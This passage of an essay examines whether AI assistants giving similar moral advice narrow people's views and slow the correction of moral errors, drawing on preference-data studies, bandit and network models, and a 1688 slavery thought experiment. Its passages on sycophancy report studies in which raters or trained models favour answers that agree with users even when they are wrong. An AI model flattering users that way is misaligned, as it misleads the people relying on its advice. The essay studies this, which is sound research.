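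- *Matching a population's distribution:* if 30% of people would base their answer on what children owe their parents, 30% of the assistant's answers do so too. One user might read, "You owe him this", and the next, "You never agreed to this, so the choice is yours."

The first kind deals most directly with missing reasons, because Daniel reads about filial debt without having to ask. But everyone reads much the same list, so any reason left off it is missing for everyone. Steerability helps people who know what they want, but it is difficult for them to ask for a reason they haven't noticed is missing.

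Matching a population's views would preserve variety among users, even though each user might see only one view. It would also preserve the population's mistakes, and Ruth might not like to learn that the advice she got depended on chance. Someone also has to choose the population. Norwegians' views about parents may be a poor guide for a user in Korea, or for a Korean living in Norway.

### What people choose and what models write

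To use any of these approaches, a developer has to find out what different people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of collecting ratings can't show this, because the answers people rate are too alike.

The researchers first compared the answers people prefer with those that models write. They prepared 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each had four answers: two from opposite ends of a scale of values, one balanced, and one that Llama 3.3 had written by default. A total of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, each chose their favourite answers to 20 of the requests. The researchers also had 21 models write their own answers to the requests.

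The main analysis used two scales based on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. People's scores were centred near the balanced answers but varied widely within every country. When answering in English, all 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' minimum on both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted toward traditional and security values in Hindi.

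Some of the variety among people is probably due to chance. Each person's score on a scale came from only about seven choices, so even people who chose at random would have looked quite different from one another. But chance wouldn't explain why every model leaned the same way. The study also compared what people like to read with what models write, so it doesn't show how varied the answers would be if people asked their friends instead.

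### Why ordinary samples hide minority views

To collect ratings, a developer usually has a model independently write several answers to a request and asks people to pick the best. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular answers, people who want a religious one will rarely have one to choose.

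On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values. This is the rate expected if each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. In the other 85% of sets, someone who prefers traditional values must choose among four answers without them. Their choice might reflect the length or tone they prefer, but not their preference for traditional values. Recruiting more raters with traditional views wouldn't solve this, because they would see the same four answers.

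The proposed fix is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, the researchers had one model write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

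The researchers then tested whether models could learn these preferences through training. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. When the sets came from ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the originals on that value little more than half the time, even when 21 different models had written the answers. With the new method, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that models can learn the preferences from the new sets. It doesn't show that real users would be happier with the trained models, because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results.

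Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of them are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how much people disagree about the same request as well as which answer is most popular.

Training an assistant on more varied preferences doesn't have to teach it to flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters chose the more agreeable answer only 1.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 10.6 in an older Anthropic dataset. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters,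 the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment chose the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often. The datasets differ in their raters, requests and answers, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Ordinary users can also steer framing with the instruction that produced the varied answers. It names no particular value, so Daniel could ask for several answers based on different values without knowing that filial debt was missing. But 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer, and Daniel would have to doubt the first answer enough to ask for more.

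### Training toward a chosen mix

Even with varied answers to choose from, ordinary training can amplify a small majority among raters, as in the earlier example where 60% became 98%. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each view should appear and penalise the model for departing from that mix. In theory, each view's share of the answers after training is then:

new share ∝ (share after ordinary training)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a

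Here a is between 0 and 1 and increases with the penalty. If the developer sets a target of 60% for the majority view and 40% for the minority view, and a is 0.5, the minority view rises from 2% of answers to about 10%. If a is 0.9, it rises to about 32%. The method doesn't change which answers the model is more likely to give within each view, so the model can still learn to argue both sides well.

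One language model picks out the requests where the issue arises, and another rates where each answer stands on it. The developer applies the target to all these answers together, so the model doesn't have to give a different view each time the same person asks. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, this method moved the mix of views closer to the target while the model also learned a separate preference. The researchers chose the pairs of opposing values for these tests in advance, and any view they left out would have no target share.

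### Developers' rules on contested questions

The largest companies have chosen something close to the first kind of pluralism. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This reticence mainly covers questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, an assistant should describe the significant views fairly and generally take no side on moral questions, but it should plainly condemn clear violations of human rights. OpenAI has since revised the document, and Dierking and colleagues cite a version dated 18 August 2026.

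In those versions, the two companies' rules differ more in wording than in what a user would notice. Someone who asks either company's assistant whether abortion is wrong should get a summary of the main positions. Both companies also let users ask for one side of an argument, for example to prepare for a debate.

These rules apply when the assistant treats a question as contested. Ruth asked what to do about a father who had fallen, which looks like a practical problem. An assistant could therefore follow its rules on abortion and euthanasia perfectly and still answer her without mentioning what children owe their parents.

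Written rules can also have unintended effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus turn 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, into scoring guides for an automated judge. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model on these guides and others on guides that favoured the opposite of each value. The copies trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

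### Is even-handedness itself a common default?

If several companies train their assistants to set out the main views and leave the decision to the user, hundreds of millions of people will get used to seeing moral questions presented that way. This format favors outlooks like Daniel's, which treat what to do about a parent as a matter of personal choice. Ruth believes she has a duty whether she chooses it or not, so an answer that lists her duty as one option among several changes its meaning. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that the models it studied rely heavily on the value of autonomy, which fits this concern.

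Balance also requires somebody to decide which views are significant enough to include. Two companies that both aim to be fair could leave out the same minority view.

The case for even-handedness begins with the need for an assistant to have some default. People readily followed advice in the trolley experiments, so a verdict would probably influence them more than a summary of views. Two people who read the same fair summary can still weigh the views differently, and they may find one that nobody around them holds. If each company instead gave its assistant a strong moral outlook, the most popular assistant would push most users in one direction.

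The defence is persuasive for questions like abortion, where the main positions are well known and a summary is likely to include them. It is weaker for questions like Ruth's, because even-handedness can't help a view the answer omits. Companies could extend their rules to practical questions with a moral side, but then someone who asked how to roast a leg of lamb might also get a paragraph on the ethics of eating it. Most users would find that tiresome, so companies have good reason not to extend the rules.

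## Whether similar moral advice would slow the correction of moral errors

Past societies accepted many practices that later generations rejected, such as slavery, the torture of suspects and husbands' control over their wives' property. Some common moral views today are probably wrong too, perhaps including some that hardly anyone disputes.

Premise 4 is that a moral monoculture would make moral errors harder to correct, because fewer people would hold and defend a different view. A common default also removes disagreements that would have prompted people to check their beliefs.

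Suppose Ruth and her brother each judge a series of two-option moral questions independently, and each is right 80% of the time. They will both be wrong on 4% of the questions and disagree on another 32%, where they can tell that one of them has made a mistake. Now suppose they both adopt the answers of an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Each now makes half as many mistakes, but they never disagree, so the share of questions on which both are wrong without any warning rises from 4% to 10%.

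The effect of a shared default on dissent depends on the size of the group. If the share of people who would think of filial debt fell from 20% to 14%, the chance that nobody in a group of ten would raise it would rise from about 11% to 22%. But in a country of 50 million adults, seven million would still think of it. A shared default is therefore more likely to keep a reason out of some conversations than to eliminate it from a whole society.

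### One record or several

Hedden and Raghavan studied whether monoculture leads people to explore too little. They used a two-armed bandit model, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown chances of success and learn only about the option they choose. Everyone picks whichever option has done better so far, and nobody experiments for the benefit of later users.

Suppose adult children can either take turns caring for a parent or leave it to one of them. Taking turns keeps the family on good terms 60% of the time, and relying on one child does so 50% of the time. Every family consults the same record of past results and picks the option with the higher success rate. If the first family to take turns falls out and the first to rely on one child does not, the record shows success rates of 0% and 100%. The second rate may fall, but it can never reach zero, so no family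 takes turns again. The chance of starting this way is 20% (0.4 × 0.5), and the record can go wrong in other ways too. If five towns each kept their own record, the chance of all five starting this way would be about 0.03%.

In Hedden and Raghavan's version, all groups begin with the same few results for each option and then learn separately. They prove that, over a long enough period, an observer who sees every group's results is less likely to be able to identify the better option in a monoculture than when there are two or more separate groups.

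The proof relies on each group eventually settling on one option. Let p be the chance that a group settles on the worse one. A monoculture is a single group, so it fails with probability p. If there are k groups and they settle on different options, results for both keep accumulating, and the observer can eventually tell which is better. The observer also gets the right answer if every group settles on the better option. So in the long run, the observer can fail only if all k groups settle on the worse option, which has probability pᵏ.

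Sharing the same early results makes separate groups less useful. Suppose those results are misleading half the time. When they are, each group has a 39% chance of failing, meaning that it settles on the worse option. Otherwise, it has a 1% chance. A single group then fails 20% of the time on average. But five groups all fail about 0.45% of the time, 14 times as often as they would if each group's chance of failing were always 20%. Communities that inherited the same moral outlook may be in a similar position.

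Dividing people into groups doesn't by itself reduce the number who, on average, end up with the worse option. With one record, there is a 20% chance that everyone does, and with many records, about 20% of the groups do. The advantage comes from comparing the groups, so somebody has to notice that the groups differ and tell the people who chose badly.

This model fits moral views better than it fits hiring, because people can adopt a moral view that others already hold. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that where everyone is free to choose the same option, the theorem gives a strong reason to prefer polyculture.

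### Disagreement that lasts long enough

In 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied similar models in which researchers see only some of one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the idea with doctors choosing between a familiar diabetes drug and a new one. Each doctor prescribes whichever seems better and learns from their own patients and from certain colleagues. In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members all shared results with one another agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse option. A run of unlucky results with the better drug could lead everyone to stop prescribing it at once.

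Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran the model with other settings and found that sharing less helped only when there were few researchers, little data and hardly any difference between the options. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six, with each member running 1,000 trials per round, raising the better option's rate to 51% reduced the benefit of sharing less to about 2 percentage points. At 53%, the benefit had effectively disappeared. In easier conditions, sharing less just slowed learning, so Rosenstock and colleagues consider it poor general advice.

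It isn't obvious which conditions moral questions resemble. A billion users are a large group, but they may have very little evidence about what is right, and that evidence may be hard to interpret.

Rosenstock and colleagues do accept Zollman's broader finding that groups learn better with what he called transient diversity, in which members pursue different options for a while before agreeing. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things can produce it, including people's reluctance to change their habits, errors in communication and sparse social networks. But diversity can last too long, as it would in a society that never stopped debating slavery. In Zollman's 2010 simulations, stubborn researchers who heard from few colleagues were often still divided after 10,000 rounds.

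Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. On the usual account, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria living in the human stomach. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines whether Palmer's study was the main reason researchers gave up the idea, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

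Conformity can also prevent a group from finding the truth. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) found that scientific communities in its model were generally less successful when their members tended to conform. *The Mix Matters* reports that moving toward other people's opinions harmed inquiry only when scientists pursued the hypothesis they already thought most likely to be true, and not when they explored more. If the same is true of moral questions, adopting an assistant's view would do less harm if people still explored other views.

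### Teams that get stuck in different places

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claimed that a random team drawn from a varied pool of capable people does better than a team of the best individuals. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives the intuition behind this claim. The top performers at a task tend to search for solutions in similar ways and get stuck in the same place. Members of a varied team start in different directions, so they are less likely to all get stuck there.

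In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the original simulation. They arranged 2,000 possible answers in a loop and gave each a random score from 1 to 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths and moved forward whenever one of them led to a better answer. When a solver got stuck, the next took over. Random teams of nine averaged 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best individual solvers, and the random team scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

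Hong and Page also offered a theorem, but Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem allows unlimited identical copies of each solver. Suppose a pool of 10,000 contains many copies of each of six solvers. Fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six, but the best 50 will all be copies of the single best solver, and together they will do no better than one alone. The theorem also assumes that all the different solvers together always find the best answer and that none always finds it alone, so its conclusion is hardly surprising.

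Thompson also ran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random team. She concludes that randomness explains the original result better than diversity does. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects most of her criticisms but agrees that randomness is important to the result.

In simulations of group problem solving, Grim and colleagues found that the best solvers on one random set of scores tended to do badly on another, so they were lucky rather than skilled. When neighbouring answers had similar scores, skill could carry over, and teams of the best individuals beat random teams. Random teams won again once the solvers had a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models can't reliably show when.

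Applying the theorem to moral questions raises further problems. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) sets out the theorem's hidden assumptions, including that all solvers rank the possible answers the same way and that none ever replaces an answer with a worse one. Ruth and Daniel rank the possible answers about their fathers differently, and either might talk the other into a worse one.

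Romaniega also argues that the theorem requires someone who can improve an answer when everyone else is stuck, rather than diversity as such. This helps clarify premise 4. A hundred people with different opinions about care homes won't correct an error if they all overlook the same reason, but one person who sees it might. Studies of overall variety could therefore miss the change that matters most.

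Grim and colleagues also found that when team members worked at the same time instead of taking turns, teams that mixed top performers with random members did best. If this holds for advice, people might do better consulting both an assistant and their friends than relying on either alone.

### A few independent users may be enough

Hedden and Raghavan point out that their theorem may exaggerate the danger. Other research on bandit problems shows that small amounts of randomness or variety in people's preferences can provide enough exploration, even if nobody is trying to explore. It also helps if some people ignore the recommendation. If 2% of a million people tried the neglected option, their 20,000 results would be enough to estimate its success rate to within about one percentage point.

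Many people ignore what assistants suggest, including about a quarter of the participants in the social media experiment. This appears to be more than enough independence to prevent everyone from settling on the same mistake.

However, people who ignore the advice help correct a shared error only if others learn from their results. In the bandit model, everyone who shares a record sees all the results in it. In practice, somebody who rejects an assistant's advice about a parent rarely publishes how it went. Even if they did, and a developer trained on their report, it could have little effect on the model, because ordinary training tends to amplify whatever most raters prefer.

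People who ignore the advice also may not explore the neglected option. A user who is told to choose a care home and instead hires a live-in carer may still not have considered what children owe their parents. Hedden and Raghavan cite work in which a few risk-seeking people explored enough for everyone, while risk-averse people contributed nothing. Most people deciding how to care for a frail parent are likely to be cautious.

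Developers could make assistants explore deliberately, as Google and Netflix do when they show people some results their systems rate lower in order to learn from the response. Some users would then get moral advice that the assistant rated worse so that later users could benefit, and few people would agree to this for a decision about their father. Adding an unfamiliar consideration to an answer would be more acceptable, because users could read it in a few seconds and ignore it if they wished.

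### No score for moral choices

The bandit model assumes that people can see how well each choice turned out, but moral choices have no agreed measure of success. Without one, an observer who compared five towns would learn that their customs differ but not which custom is best. The theorem therefore gives premise 4 little direct support.

People can see some results of moral choices, such as complaints, regret or somebody's suffering, but an assistant's default may affect which results they look for. If an assistant treats a father's care as a question of safety, his family may judge their decision by the number of falls and hospital visits. A good care home could do well by that measure every year even if he felt abandoned. The family would then keep finding support for the default without testing whether safety was the right way to judge his care.

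People can also learn about a moral view without acting on it, by reading a novel, meeting someone brought up differently or noticing that two of their principles conflict. The bandit model leaves this out, so it probably overstates how easily a society could get stuck. These ways of learning still work better if somebody holds the other view and can explain it.

### When the shared default is better

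An assistant's moral view may be better than the one it displaces. For example, a woman's relatives might all tell her that a good daughter gives up her job and never complains. An assistant that mentions her health and her brothers' share of the work could greatly improve her judgment. If millions of people in her position get the same advice, their views will become more alike, and this could be progress.

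Shared advice can also give each person more reasons to consider, since models often raise some that people miss. People's moral views would then converge partly because they had learned something, much as doctors' opinions converge when they read the same sound research.

A shared default is also easier to inspect than the advice of friends and relatives, much as Hedden and Raghavan argue that bias may be easier to find in one hiring algorithm than in many. Researchers could test chatbots for status quo bias, but they could not test everyone's relatives and clergy. A company that knows about a fault in its assistant can correct it for every user, whereas people might take generations to persuade one another.

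This argument is strong when the fault is a clear inconsistency, such as advice that changes when the options are reordered. It is weaker when the default omits something, because auditors have to know what to look for. If they are used to the same framing, a page about safety and wishes may look complete to them too. Rapid correction therefore still depends on someone outside the consensus noticing the error.

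A central update can introduce an error as quickly as it removes one. It also doesn't change what people have already learned from the assistant. Leila's brothers may keep repeating the old advice for years after the company has dropped it.

### Scripture, schoolbooks and broadcasting

Before AI assistants existed, millions of people already took moral ideas from the same few sources. Christians read the same Bible, children in many countries used standard schoolbooks, and most American television viewers once watched three networks. Moral views still changed. Slaveholders and opponents of slavery both quoted the Bible in their arguments with each other, and millions of people saw police attack civil rights marchers on television.

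A common source of moral advice could delay moral change without making it impossible. Nobody knows how much sooner slavery would have ended if its defenders had not been able to cite scripture, and a list of past moral reforms leaves out the errors that no one has corrected yet.

Those older sources were public. A congregation heard the same sermon together and could argue about it on the way home. A critic could quote a schoolbook in a newspaper, knowing that readers had used the same one. Ruth and Daniel have no common text to criticise, because their conversations are private and the wording may differ.

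Unlike a Bible, an assistant can also answer a user's objection or apply its advice to a particular case, such as a father with a broken hip. This might make an assistant more persuasive than a book, especially for someone who has no other adviser. But it also helps users disagree, because they can ask for the case against what they have just read, which a schoolchild couldn't do with a textbook.

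The most important difference for premise 4 may be that people use assistants across borders. French and Japanese schoolbooks taught different things, so people in each country could see that another way of thinking was possible. In the bandit model, separate groups are useful because someone can compare them. If people in both countries consult assistants with the same framing, they lose part of that comparison. GPT-4o mini's answers to survey questions in many languages suggested that translation doesn't necessarily restore it.

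In other ways, little has changed. People still interpret what they read, they still hear other views from family, friends and institutions, and some still gain from saying something new. Much the same forces allowed people to change their minds when the common source was a book.

### Two assistants in 1688

In 1688, four members of the Quaker meeting in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition against slavery. Higher Quaker meetings received it but took no action. The regional body in Philadelphia did not ban its members from owning slaves until 1776.

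If colonists in 1688 had used an AI assistant, a planter might have asked it how to prevent illness among the people he had enslaved. The assistant could have given sensible advice about food, shelter and rest, with or without adding that he had no right to keep them. If everyone had used an assistant that gave only the practical advice, slavery might have come to seem even more normal, because every answer would have taken it for granted. An assistant that also objected could have spread the view of that year's Germantown petition against slavery several generations earlier.

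Opposing all moral monocultures would mean opposing the second assistant too, which seems hard to defend. But people in 1688 didn't have the benefit of hindsight when choosing between the two. A company that trained its model on the books of the time and asked ordinary colonists to rate the answers would almost certainly have built the first assistant.

As a rough calculation, suppose a right default would have cut the 88 years to 20 and a wrong one would have extended them to 200. If q is the chance that the default is right, the expected delay is 20q + 200(1 − q) years, which is less than 88 only if q is above about 62%. The choice therefore depends on the default's accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. An assistant could be right about nearly everything else and still fall well short of 62% on those questions, particularly if it learned from the people who were wrong.

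If critics could find and fix a wrong default soon enough that it caused a delay of 100 years instead of 200, the default would need to be right only 15% of the time. These figures are invented and leave out cases where most people are right and the assistant misleads them. But they suggest that developers may gain more from making defaults easy to challenge than from trying to make every one correct.

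The abolitionist assistant would also have met more resistance. Slaveholders would have noticed its views, complained and switched to a competitor, while the assistant that took slavery for granted would have offended few of the people who were free to complain. In the social media experiment, participants were more likely to notice the model's slant when it contradicted their own views. A default may therefore be better at preserving a popular error than at spreading the view that would correct it.

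### Whether moral truth depends on opinion

Calling the petitioners right assumes that slavery was wrong even when most colonists accepted it. Philosophers disagree about what would make a claim like that true. Moral realists think that moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes. On this view, a whole society can be mistaken, and a shared default can keep it mistaken for longer, so Premise 4 makes sense.

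According to a simple form of cultural relativism, an act is wrong only if the standards of the society in question forbid it. If that were true, the petitioners of 1688 would have been mistaken. A society's basic moral standards could not be wrong, so a shared default could not preserve errors in them. The default could even make a view true by persuading enough people to accept it. Relativists might still dislike moral monoculture because it makes societies more alike, but not because it prevents them from discovering what is right.

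On a third account, a moral view is mistaken if the people who hold it would reject it after better reflection. This makes moral truth depend on people's attitudes without making every popular view correct. Premise 4 still holds, because people can't reflect on a reason they never encounter. If Ruth lost her belief in filial debt only because no one mentioned it, and would have kept it after considering every argument, she is mistaken by her own standards.

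The third account also creates a difficulty, because where reflection leads may depend on where it starts. People who start with an assistant's emphasis on autonomy might reach a different view of what children owe their parents than people who start with duty, even if both groups reflect equally carefully. In that case, a default would partly determine what counts as right for its users, and there may be no neutral way to say whether they had gained or lost by it.

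For a realist, the harm from a shared default also depends on how likely the default is to be right. An assistant that presents slavery as an open question does little good, because people have examined the arguments for slavery and found them very bad. People have much less reason to be confident about what children owe their parents, or what humans owe to animals. Keeping several views in circulation is more valuable on those questions, even to someone who already favours one view.

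Agreement with a model's moral default is a poor reason for confidence in it if the default itself produced the agreement. Most colonists in 1688 could have defended slavery by pointing out that nearly everyone they knew supported it. Confidence is more reasonable when a view has held up against capable critics, so developers who want to justify a confident default need people who will still argue against it.
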